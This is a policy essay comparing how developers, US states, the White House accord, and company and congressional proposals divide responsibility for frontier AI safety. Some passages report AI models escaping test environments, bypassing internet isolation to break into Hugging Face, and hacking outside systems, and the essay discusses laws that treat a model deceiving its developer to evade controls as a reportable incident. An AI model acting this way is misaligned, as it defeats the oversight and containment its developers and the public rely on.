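# Who should be responsible for AI safety: developers, governments, courts or standards bodies?

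## What AI safety requires and who does it today

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from seriously harming people. The argument over who should do that work is mostly about frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI since September 2025, and all three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.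 Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers currently do most of the protective work themselves. They set the danger limits, run the tests and decide whether to release. Whether they should keep doing this is hard to discuss as a single question, because "responsibility for AI safety" covers several jobs and a government that takes over one of them may take over only part of what comes with it.

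### Nine safety functions

A safety function is one distinct task in protecting the public. Nine of them matter here:

- deciding acceptable risk, meaning how much danger to the public to allow in exchange for a model's benefits
- writing standards that turn that decision into rules a company can follow
- testing what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold
- checking the tests, so that someone other than the tester confirms they were sound
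- authorising or stopping release
- monitoring use for abuse and malfunction once people have the model
- reporting and investigating incidents
- compensating victims
- emergency response, such as patching software under attack or containing an outbreak

Different people can be responsible for different items on this list, and rival proposals for governing AI often differ only on some of them. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) analyzes five American proposals by asking who would govern what, and how. OpenAI's 2023 account of its own approach assigned almost everything to OpenAI's teams, with a joint board with Microsoft for deployment decisions and outsiders for part of the testing. Three civil society groups proposed instead that federal agencies enforce existing law, that Congress ban unacceptable uses, and that independent auditors with full access to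 data monitor systems after release, though developers would still have to demonstrate that they comply. Both proposals require developers to do much of the work, but they differ on who checks that work and who can overrule it.

### Work, cost, decision and liability

For any function, four things can move separately from one party to another: the work, its cost, the power to decide, and liability, which is the legal duty to pay for harm.

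From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a frontier developer with revenues above $500 million to hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with the act. This moves part of the checking work to an outsider but leaves the cost, the power to decide and liability where they were. The developer pays the auditor, though it may not tie the fee to the findings, and also pays a share of what the state spends on running the scheme. It still defines the thresholds at which it counts a model as dangerous, and it can still release a model after an unfavorable audit. The act gives victims no new right to sue and leaves their existing rights unchanged.

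Other combinations are equally possible. A government could pay for all the testing and leave the decision to companies. A court could make a developer pay damages for a disaster even if no official had examined the model.

### What developers do under their own rules

A developer's main tool is its safety framework, published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by December 2025.

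Most of these frameworks work the same way. The company picks a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would become seriously dangerous without new protection. It tests its models against that threshold, typically both during training and before release. If a model reaches the threshold, the company tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy) and adds measures to stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability. If these safeguards fall short, the company holds back the release or, under some frameworks, stops development.

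A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, when it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", but OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient.

The frameworks share an outline but differ in what they commit to and which dangers they cover. By METR's count, nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine name conditions for halting deployment, and eight name conditions for halting development. Cohere's has no halting conditions of either kind. Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's also covers manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. A model that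 learned to deceive its developers could therefore trigger one company's rules but not another's. Each developer currently decides for itself which dangers to consider and how much risk to accept.

### Who else tests the models

Developers let some outside organizations test their models. One is METR, which OpenAI's 2023 document listed among the company's testers when METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center. The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes voluntary agreements under which CAISI evaluates major developers' models before release, chiefly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests models by agreement with the companies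 that make them. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025.

All of this testing is voluntary for developers, and testers who find a worrying result have no legal power to hold the model back. The public bodies have taken on a share of the work and, since taxpayers fund them, a share of the cost.

### What the state laws require

California's law, SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

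California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a practice that was previously voluntary. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law sets no minimum for outside participation. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models inside the company. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

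The most interesting provision is the fine of up to $1 million for a developer that breaks its own framework, which companies could previously do without consequence. But the company still writes the framework, and can rewrite it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million mark, and most frontier companies are far bigger than that.

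New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike California's law, it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with authority to make rules. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private parties cannot sue under the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

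Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that carries fines on the same scale. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its yearly independent audit as the requirement that goes beyond the other two states' laws. New York's legislature had passed a similar clause, but it was later removed, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Show Your Work* (2026), attributes to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The Center also points out that the Illinois auditors check companies against the companies' own standards. This is a procedural audit, whereas a substantive audit would assess whether the system is safe enough. A developer with lax safety thresholds should therefore pass the Illinois audit if it documents well that it followed them.

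All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents". California allows 15 days, while the New York State Senate (2026) text and the Illinois act allow 72 hours. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer does not have to report a theft under that category if no one has yet been hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts even without an injury, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

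After a report arrives, state officials must review it. None of the three laws sets up a standing team of investigators like those that examine air crashes. Other countries are not obviously ahead. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

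### What the June 2026 executive order adds

Federal action has concentrated on hacking. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, due by 1 August 2026 according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Under this framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

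Here a public official does have a power to decide, but only over classification. Developers do not have to submit models, and section 3 states that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-release approval. The benchmark does not cover biological or chemical dangers, which remain subject to CAISI's voluntary testing.

The order goes further on emergency response by setting up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find software flaws and coordinate the patches. It also instructs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The table summarizes these arrangements for the United States. The EU's AI Act imposes further duties in Europe.

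| Safety function | Who performs it in December 2026 | What US rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding acceptable risk | Each developer | State laws define a catastrophe but set no tolerable probability |
| Writing standards | Developers; NIST offers voluntary guidance | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it |
| Testing | Developers; CAISI, UK AISI and METR by agreement | Summaries of risk assessments at release |
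| Checking the tests | Outside evaluators, where developers invite them | Yearly compliance audit in Illinois from 2028 |
| Authorising or stopping release | Developers | No safety approval; early federal access is voluntary |
| Monitoring use | Developers and the companies that deploy their models | Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use |
| Reporting and investigating incidents | Developers report, state offices review | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York (from 2027) and Illinois |
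| Compensating victims | Courts, under general law | No new right to sue under the three state laws |
| Emergency response | Public agencies, with help from developers | Federal clearinghouse for software flaws |

### How experts assign responsibility

People who study AI risk do not think that every function a government takes on is one fewer for developers, though the table might suggest it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Of the 272, 214 finished all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks that they knew about, the experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

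Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. Governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards bodies) also received 4 to 5 on most. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 to 3, although the experts thought them among the most exposed to harm.

The rating form allowed this result because nobody had to divide a fixed number of points among the actors. But the panel could still have given regulators a low score, such as 2, if it had wanted them to stay out of the way, and it did not. Two parties can both bear a high degree of responsibility for the same risk, because increasing one party's responsibility in this sense does not reduce the other's. For example, a developer can be fully responsible for testing its model properly while a government is fully responsible for making sure that somebody does.

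The study cannot show which public institutions should be responsible, because it grouped governments, regulators and standards bodies together and had no category for courts or insurers. Its definition of responsibility also combined the obligation to act, the capability to act and causal influence over the harm, so a rating of 5 for governments could reflect a strong duty but very little capability. The panel leaned towards universities and research organisations, with nine members from frontier AI companies and twelve from government. Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility spread over many actors can end up with none of them, which is a good reason to assign particular functions to named actors and say who makes the final decision on each.

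The experts also gave moderate to high ratings, on many risks, to deployers, the companies and agencies that use someone else's model. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that a deployer should have the final say over what an AI system does in its business, because the deployer knows the setting and bears the consequences. Wang writes from a private company and recommends a control system of Wang's own design, so the paper is partly advocacy. But the point about knowing the setting is sound, since a developer may know exactly what its model can do without knowing whether a given bank transfer is authorised. Wang still leaves developers strong authority over the release of dangerous capabilities. Qiao and colleagues similarly argue that duties should follow each party's actual control over models, permissions and applications. Under that rule, a bank that lets an AI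 agent move money would answer for the permissions it granted, and the developer would answer for the safeguards it built into the model.

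## The case for leaving safety decisions to developers

Developers already do most of the safety work and make most of the safety decisions, and some people think they should continue to do so. On this view, the company that builds a model should test it, decide how much danger is acceptable and choose when to release it, while the government should pursue people who misuse it. President Trump holds roughly this position. When six AI companies signed a safety accord with him in September 2026, he told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

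### Knowledge and speed

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. A central planner cannot collect it, partly because a lot of it is never written down. The same argument applies to AI. An outside official can read a test score, but the engineers who trained the model know how hard they tried to draw out a dangerous ability and what odd behavior appeared during months of internal use. Trump made a simpler version of the argument after the signing, saying it is hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because "they're very complex" (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

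This is a good argument for having developers do the testing, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much danger to accept. Hayek thought people would use their local knowledge well because prices reflect what their choices cost everyone else. A manufacturer pays more for tin when it is scarce, but a developer that accepts a small chance of causing an epidemic pays nothing for that chance when it releases the model. Developers also lack some of the relevant knowledge. A public health agency, for example, knows far better than a developer how quickly it could contain an outbreak.

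One argument for leaving safety decisions to developers is that a company can rewrite its safety rules in weeks, whereas a legislature takes years. Illinois passed its audit requirement in July 2026, and the first audits are not due until 2028. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in a December 2024 report by the House's AI task force, though by Duball's account he also blamed a lack of consensus.

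In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Opponents of early AI laws stress the first half of this Collingridge dilemma and argue that a legislature that acts now will probably require the wrong things. California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations is a plausible example, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If developers learn to get the same abilities with less computing power, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, while developers of harmless models above it would still have to do the paperwork.

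But the second half of the dilemma counts against waiting. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse. A law that lets an agency update the threshold fits that advice. Publishing a model's weights cannot be reversed, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

The need for speed also doesn't show that each company should decide alone, because an industry body with binding rules might be fast enough too. BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for American industries, agrees that new capabilities emerge faster than agencies can write rules. But it distinguishes voluntary review from self-regulation in its article *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability or Industry Self-Regulation*.

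### Customers and national governments

The usual argument for trusting developers with safety decisions is that unsafe products lose customers. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House, "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A bank will hesitate to let an AI agent into its systems if the developer's other agents have been breaking into computers. Business customers are also helping to write the rules. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies and more than 250 Fortune 500 executives.

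Customers mostly punish failures that they can see and that hurt them. Customer pressure should therefore work fairly well against leaked data or an agent that deletes files. It works much less well against a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen, because most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer and the punishment would come after the catastrophe. Competition may further weaken developers' incentive to prevent harm. An article in Lawfare argues that rival labs will keep giving up safety at the margin until they have a lawful way to coordinate.

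Even a fairly strict test for new regulation allows public rules here. *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, would reserve new governance for clear market failures and cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development. (FINRA is the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers.) Harm to people who have no dealings with the company is a standard example of market failure.

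The last argument is that governments serve national interests, but AI risks cross borders. Capelouto (2026), in *Why we can't rely on governments to handle AI safety*, quotes Samm Sacks, an expert on technology in US-China relations: "cyber vulnerabilities don't map neatly onto state borders". A government may want to keep a newly discovered flaw secret so that it can spy on a rival, whereas a company with customers in both countries has a reason to get the flaw fixed everywhere.

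Governments can also abuse their power to oversee AI. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at Cato, warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the federal government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. An official with the authority to block dangerous models might use it against a model whose answers the president dislikes.

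That worry is reasonable, but it is at least as good a reason to give a regulator narrow powers and allow appeals to a court as it is to have no regulator. The point about borders has a similar weakness. Frontier developers have home governments too, and some of their leaders talk about the technology in national terms. After the September meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of the need to win the AI race and "win safely". If the problem is too broad for national governments acting alone, an agreement between them would address it more directly than leaving the decision to companies that are mostly based in one country.

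### The White House accord

The fullest official statement of the developers' case is the accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

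Its premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the words that the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* reproduces. Each company promises four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
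2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

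Banks use a similar structure. The staff who take risks control them first, a separate risk department checks those staff, and auditors check both and report to the board. But a bank also has a public supervisor, who can fine it or restrict its business if all these layers fail. The accord has no such supervisor. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". The nearest thing to a penalty comes from California, which could fine a large developer for breaking these promises if the developer had copied them into its published safety framework.

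The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in early December with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Layer | Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
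| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External audit | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also have little to audit at first, since each company can hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to exist. The auditor assesses whether controls work as the company intended, so the audit is closer to a procedural one, like the one in Illinois, than to a substantive one.

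When the task force started work in October, it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). But the accord gives it no power to penalize companies that ignore the warning.

### How supporters and critics read the accord

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londoño welcomes the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

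Londoño supports self-regulation, but his other writing shows that he does not want developers to operate without any law. His position is compatible with a federal statute that is uniform and has a clear purpose. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he discusses a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell and allows that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it overrides state rules, because a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. He also criticized the government's voluntary, unpublished testing framework for not making its purpose clear (Cato Institute, *Cato's Londoño: Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won't Reassure Anyone*).

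Critics object that the accord does not change the companies' incentives. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, which the public bears. Some signatories do not consider the accord sufficient either, and Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start".

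Amodei and Meta may have different next steps in mind, since Amodei is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development and Meta opposes letting the government review models before release.

### Meta's offer of early access

Meta rejects review before release but offers the government early access to its models during training. Officials would learn about a dangerous ability sooner than if they saw only the finished model, which would give them more time to patch software or warn hospitals. Meta would still decide whether and when to release the model.

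Developers have an advantage in timing because they can act while a model is still being tested. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing, although much of the debate assumes that a model becomes dangerous only on release. The OpenAI model behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had bypassed a mechanism that should have isolated it from the internet. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent any of these incidents.

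Early access does not replace a later review, because the model keeps changing. Further training can add abilities that officials did not see, and developers often add safeguards against misuse last. Officials who test a half-trained model learn what to prepare for, but not whether the finished version is safe to release. A later review matters most when the developer publishes the model's weights, as Meta did for years with Llama, because the developer cannot take them back if the model turns out to be unsafe.

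Meta's offer therefore gives governments information but leaves the decision with Meta. This is enough if the main problem is that governments find out too late. If officials and the company disagree about whether a risk is worth taking, early access lets them discuss it sooner, but Meta still decides. Whether a private company should make the final decision about a danger to the public is partly a question about democracy, which better information cannot settle.

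### Checks inside the company

Supporters of self-regulation can reply that the people within a company have different interests. A company can divide power internally so that those who want to release a model have to convince others who gain nothing from the release.

One way to do this is to set up a safety board. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its directors, the Safety and Security Committee, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Altman, the chief executive, does not sit on it. The accord's second and fourth layers apply the same idea by having a separate team check the controls and by getting reports on them to directors without depending on the executives who run the product.

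Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust changes who elects the company's board. Shareholders ordinarily elect a company's directors, so directors who keep sacrificing profit for safety may lose their seats. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit, but that alone would not protect them from unhappy shareholders. So in 2023 the company created the trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and gave it a special class of shares with the right to elect some of the directors, eventually a majority. Those directors can overrule or replace the chief executive, and investors cannot vote them out in the normal way. The trustees do not approve models themselves.

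The objection is that such checks fail when they are most needed. OpenAI's board had about as much formal power as a board can have when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. It controlled the company through a non-profit and owed investors no duty to maximize profit. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The case is an imperfect test of a safety decision, because the directors had accused him of a lack of candor rather than of releasing a dangerous model. But a board that could not enforce a dismissal would probably have been no better at stopping a lucrative product.

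Companies can ignore warnings from lower-ranking employees with less public notice. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's summary, company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

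Anthropic's trust should be sturdier than OpenAI's old board in one respect, because its trustees can shape the board gradually and do not have to win a sudden confrontation with a popular chief executive. But a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The money at stake has grown greatly since 2023. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale, as Basu describes it, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". In taking this sensible precaution, he implicitly acknowledged that outside shareholders could make those decisions harder.

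### Deciding and paying

People sometimes also argue that developers should be responsible for safety because they create the risk and profit from it, so they should bear the cost. This "polluter pays" principle supports making developers fund safety work and accept liability for harm, but it doesn't establish who should make safety decisions. For example, a factory can pay for its own filters and compensate its neighbors while a public agency sets the limit on its smoke.

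The accord uses the word "responsible" without distinguishing between making safety decisions and paying for harm. The companies accept responsibility for developing their technology safely, and they will do the work and hire the auditors, but the four layers include no promise to compensate anyone if the controls fail. A person could consistently want the opposite arrangement, in which officials decide what developers may release, and developers pay for government testing and any damage.

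Supporters of developer control should also want developers to bear the losses from risky releases. Their case depends on companies having good reasons to use their knowledge carefully, and a company has much less reason to be careful if it keeps the profits from a risky release while strangers bear most of the losses.

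## The case for a public regulator that can stop a release

Many people who think developers should run and pay for the testing still want a public authority to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The United States handles medicines roughly this way. The manufacturer runs and funds the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether the drug can go on sale. Supporters of a similar arrangement for AI include consumer groups, members of Congress from both parties and the head of one of the largest developers.

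### Consent, bias and competition

Releasing an AI model can endanger people who never agreed to the risk. An airline passenger accepts a small risk in exchange for a trip, but someone could catch an engineered virus without ever having used the model that helped to make it. A developer cannot ask everyone in the world for permission, so somebody has to decide on their behalf. An elected government has a better claim to do that than a company, because voters can remove the government.

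The principle that nobody should judge their own case also supports an outside regulator, even if developers act in good faith. Evidence about a new model is often ambiguous. A test might show that it helps beginners with some steps of making a pathogen but not others, and someone has to decide whether that is enough to hold back a product worth billions of dollars. Honest people with a stake in the answer tend to resolve such doubts in their own favor. Tom Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses the need to ensure that AI labs' decisions serve the public interest. A regulator like the Federal Communications Commission, which Wheeler used to chair, has no investors to satisfy.

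Finally, only a state can bind every competitor. If one developer holds back a risky model, it may lose customers to another that doesn't. Unlike the White House accord, a statute would apply to every company that sells in the country. It would not reach a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights abroad, so the argument is stronger for a market as large as the American or European one, which few developers can afford to leave.

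Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate on 16 September 2026 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked Congress to empower the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. They also asked it to require independent audits and to let states go further.

Some civil society groups, including the three in Narayanan and colleagues' comparison, would also put the burden on developers to show that their systems are not harmful. This matters most when tests are inconclusive. An inconclusive result now usually leaves the developer free to release the model, but with the burden reversed, the developer could not release it. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, so a demand for full proof would amount to a ban. A workable rule has to specify how much evidence is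 enough. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, sets a fairly low standard in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), saying developers should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide release.

Dario Amodei used to think binding rules were premature. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says the Collingridge dilemma counted against a detailed law in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take, so Anthropic supported transparency laws first. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing and a government power to block or reverse a release. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's summary of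 its proposals, the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework in June. The framework covers a developer if it develops models that take more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

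The obligations concern four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. A developer would test its models for each risk, publish the results when it releases a significantly more capable model, and publish a report on its overall risk every six months. It would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, which would close a gap in the state laws.

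Each developer would also have to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and say in a published review whether it agrees with the developer about how dangerous those models are. This is much closer to a substantive audit than the Illinois requirement. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A government agency might eventually do these reviews itself.

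Anthropic is less definite about the power to block. It offers "possible approaches" rather than a recommendation, and says governments could start with something lighter. In the version it describes, an agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations
- the evaluator was not qualified or not independent
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access
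- the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Separate civil penalties for skipping evaluations or failing to report incidents would grow with repeated violations and the company's global revenue.

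Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency, partly to guard against an official who blocks models for political reasons. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly. The most important limit is that the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. If the developer and the evaluator both missed a danger that government scientists spotted, the agency would have no grounds to intervene. This limit would leave much of the decision about acceptable risk to the evaluator, which would judge whether a risk was "significant".

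The framework is also less like aircraft certification than Amodei's comparison suggests. A developer publishes its test results when it deploys a model, and the outside evaluation happens regularly rather than before each release. A dangerous model could therefore reach the public before an independent evaluator has examined it. Legislators could fix this by requiring the outside evaluation before each release.

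Anthropic has since reportedly taken a narrower draft bill to Congress. It would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* gives the trigger as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures resemble the definition of catastrophe in state law and describe a harm to prevent, not one that must happen before the government can act, so critics were a little unfair to say the bill let companies dictate acceptable body counts. The requirement that a risk be imminent seems more important than the figures. In the June framework, imminence mattered only for speeding up the court process or acting before a court had ruled. Under the draft bill, the government might be unable to act on a serious risk that is less immediate, such as a model that could help someone build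 a weapon over the next two years.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) gives the central role to CAISI, the US government's testing office. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test what each model can do and whether its safeguards work, then recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response.

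But CAISI could not block a release. OpenAI says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, yet it leaves each deployment decision with the developer. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, say for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under OpenAI's plan, officials could examine a model before release if CAISI finished in time, but they could not act on what they found. Anthropic's plan would give them the power to act without guaranteeing that they see the model first. If these decisions should be public, the regulator would need to be able to examine a model before release and act on what it finds.

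The companies also disagree about when federal law should override state laws. OpenAI wants a comprehensive federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own framework.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. That capacity is small, since CAISI's appropriation was $15 million in June, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). This is 1.5% of the research budget at which Anthropic's framework would start to cover a developer. With a deadline that favors release, Congress could weaken the scheme just by underfunding CAISI. The institute also suggests that government testers might be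 faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs to cover.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals as of early December 2026, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Neither company's June proposal would firmly commit the government to as much.

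| Bill | Who tests | Who decides on release | Who would probably pay for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | Developers |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each advanced model | Developers |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The developer, if it meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block the model | Taxpayers, unless Congress charges a fee |

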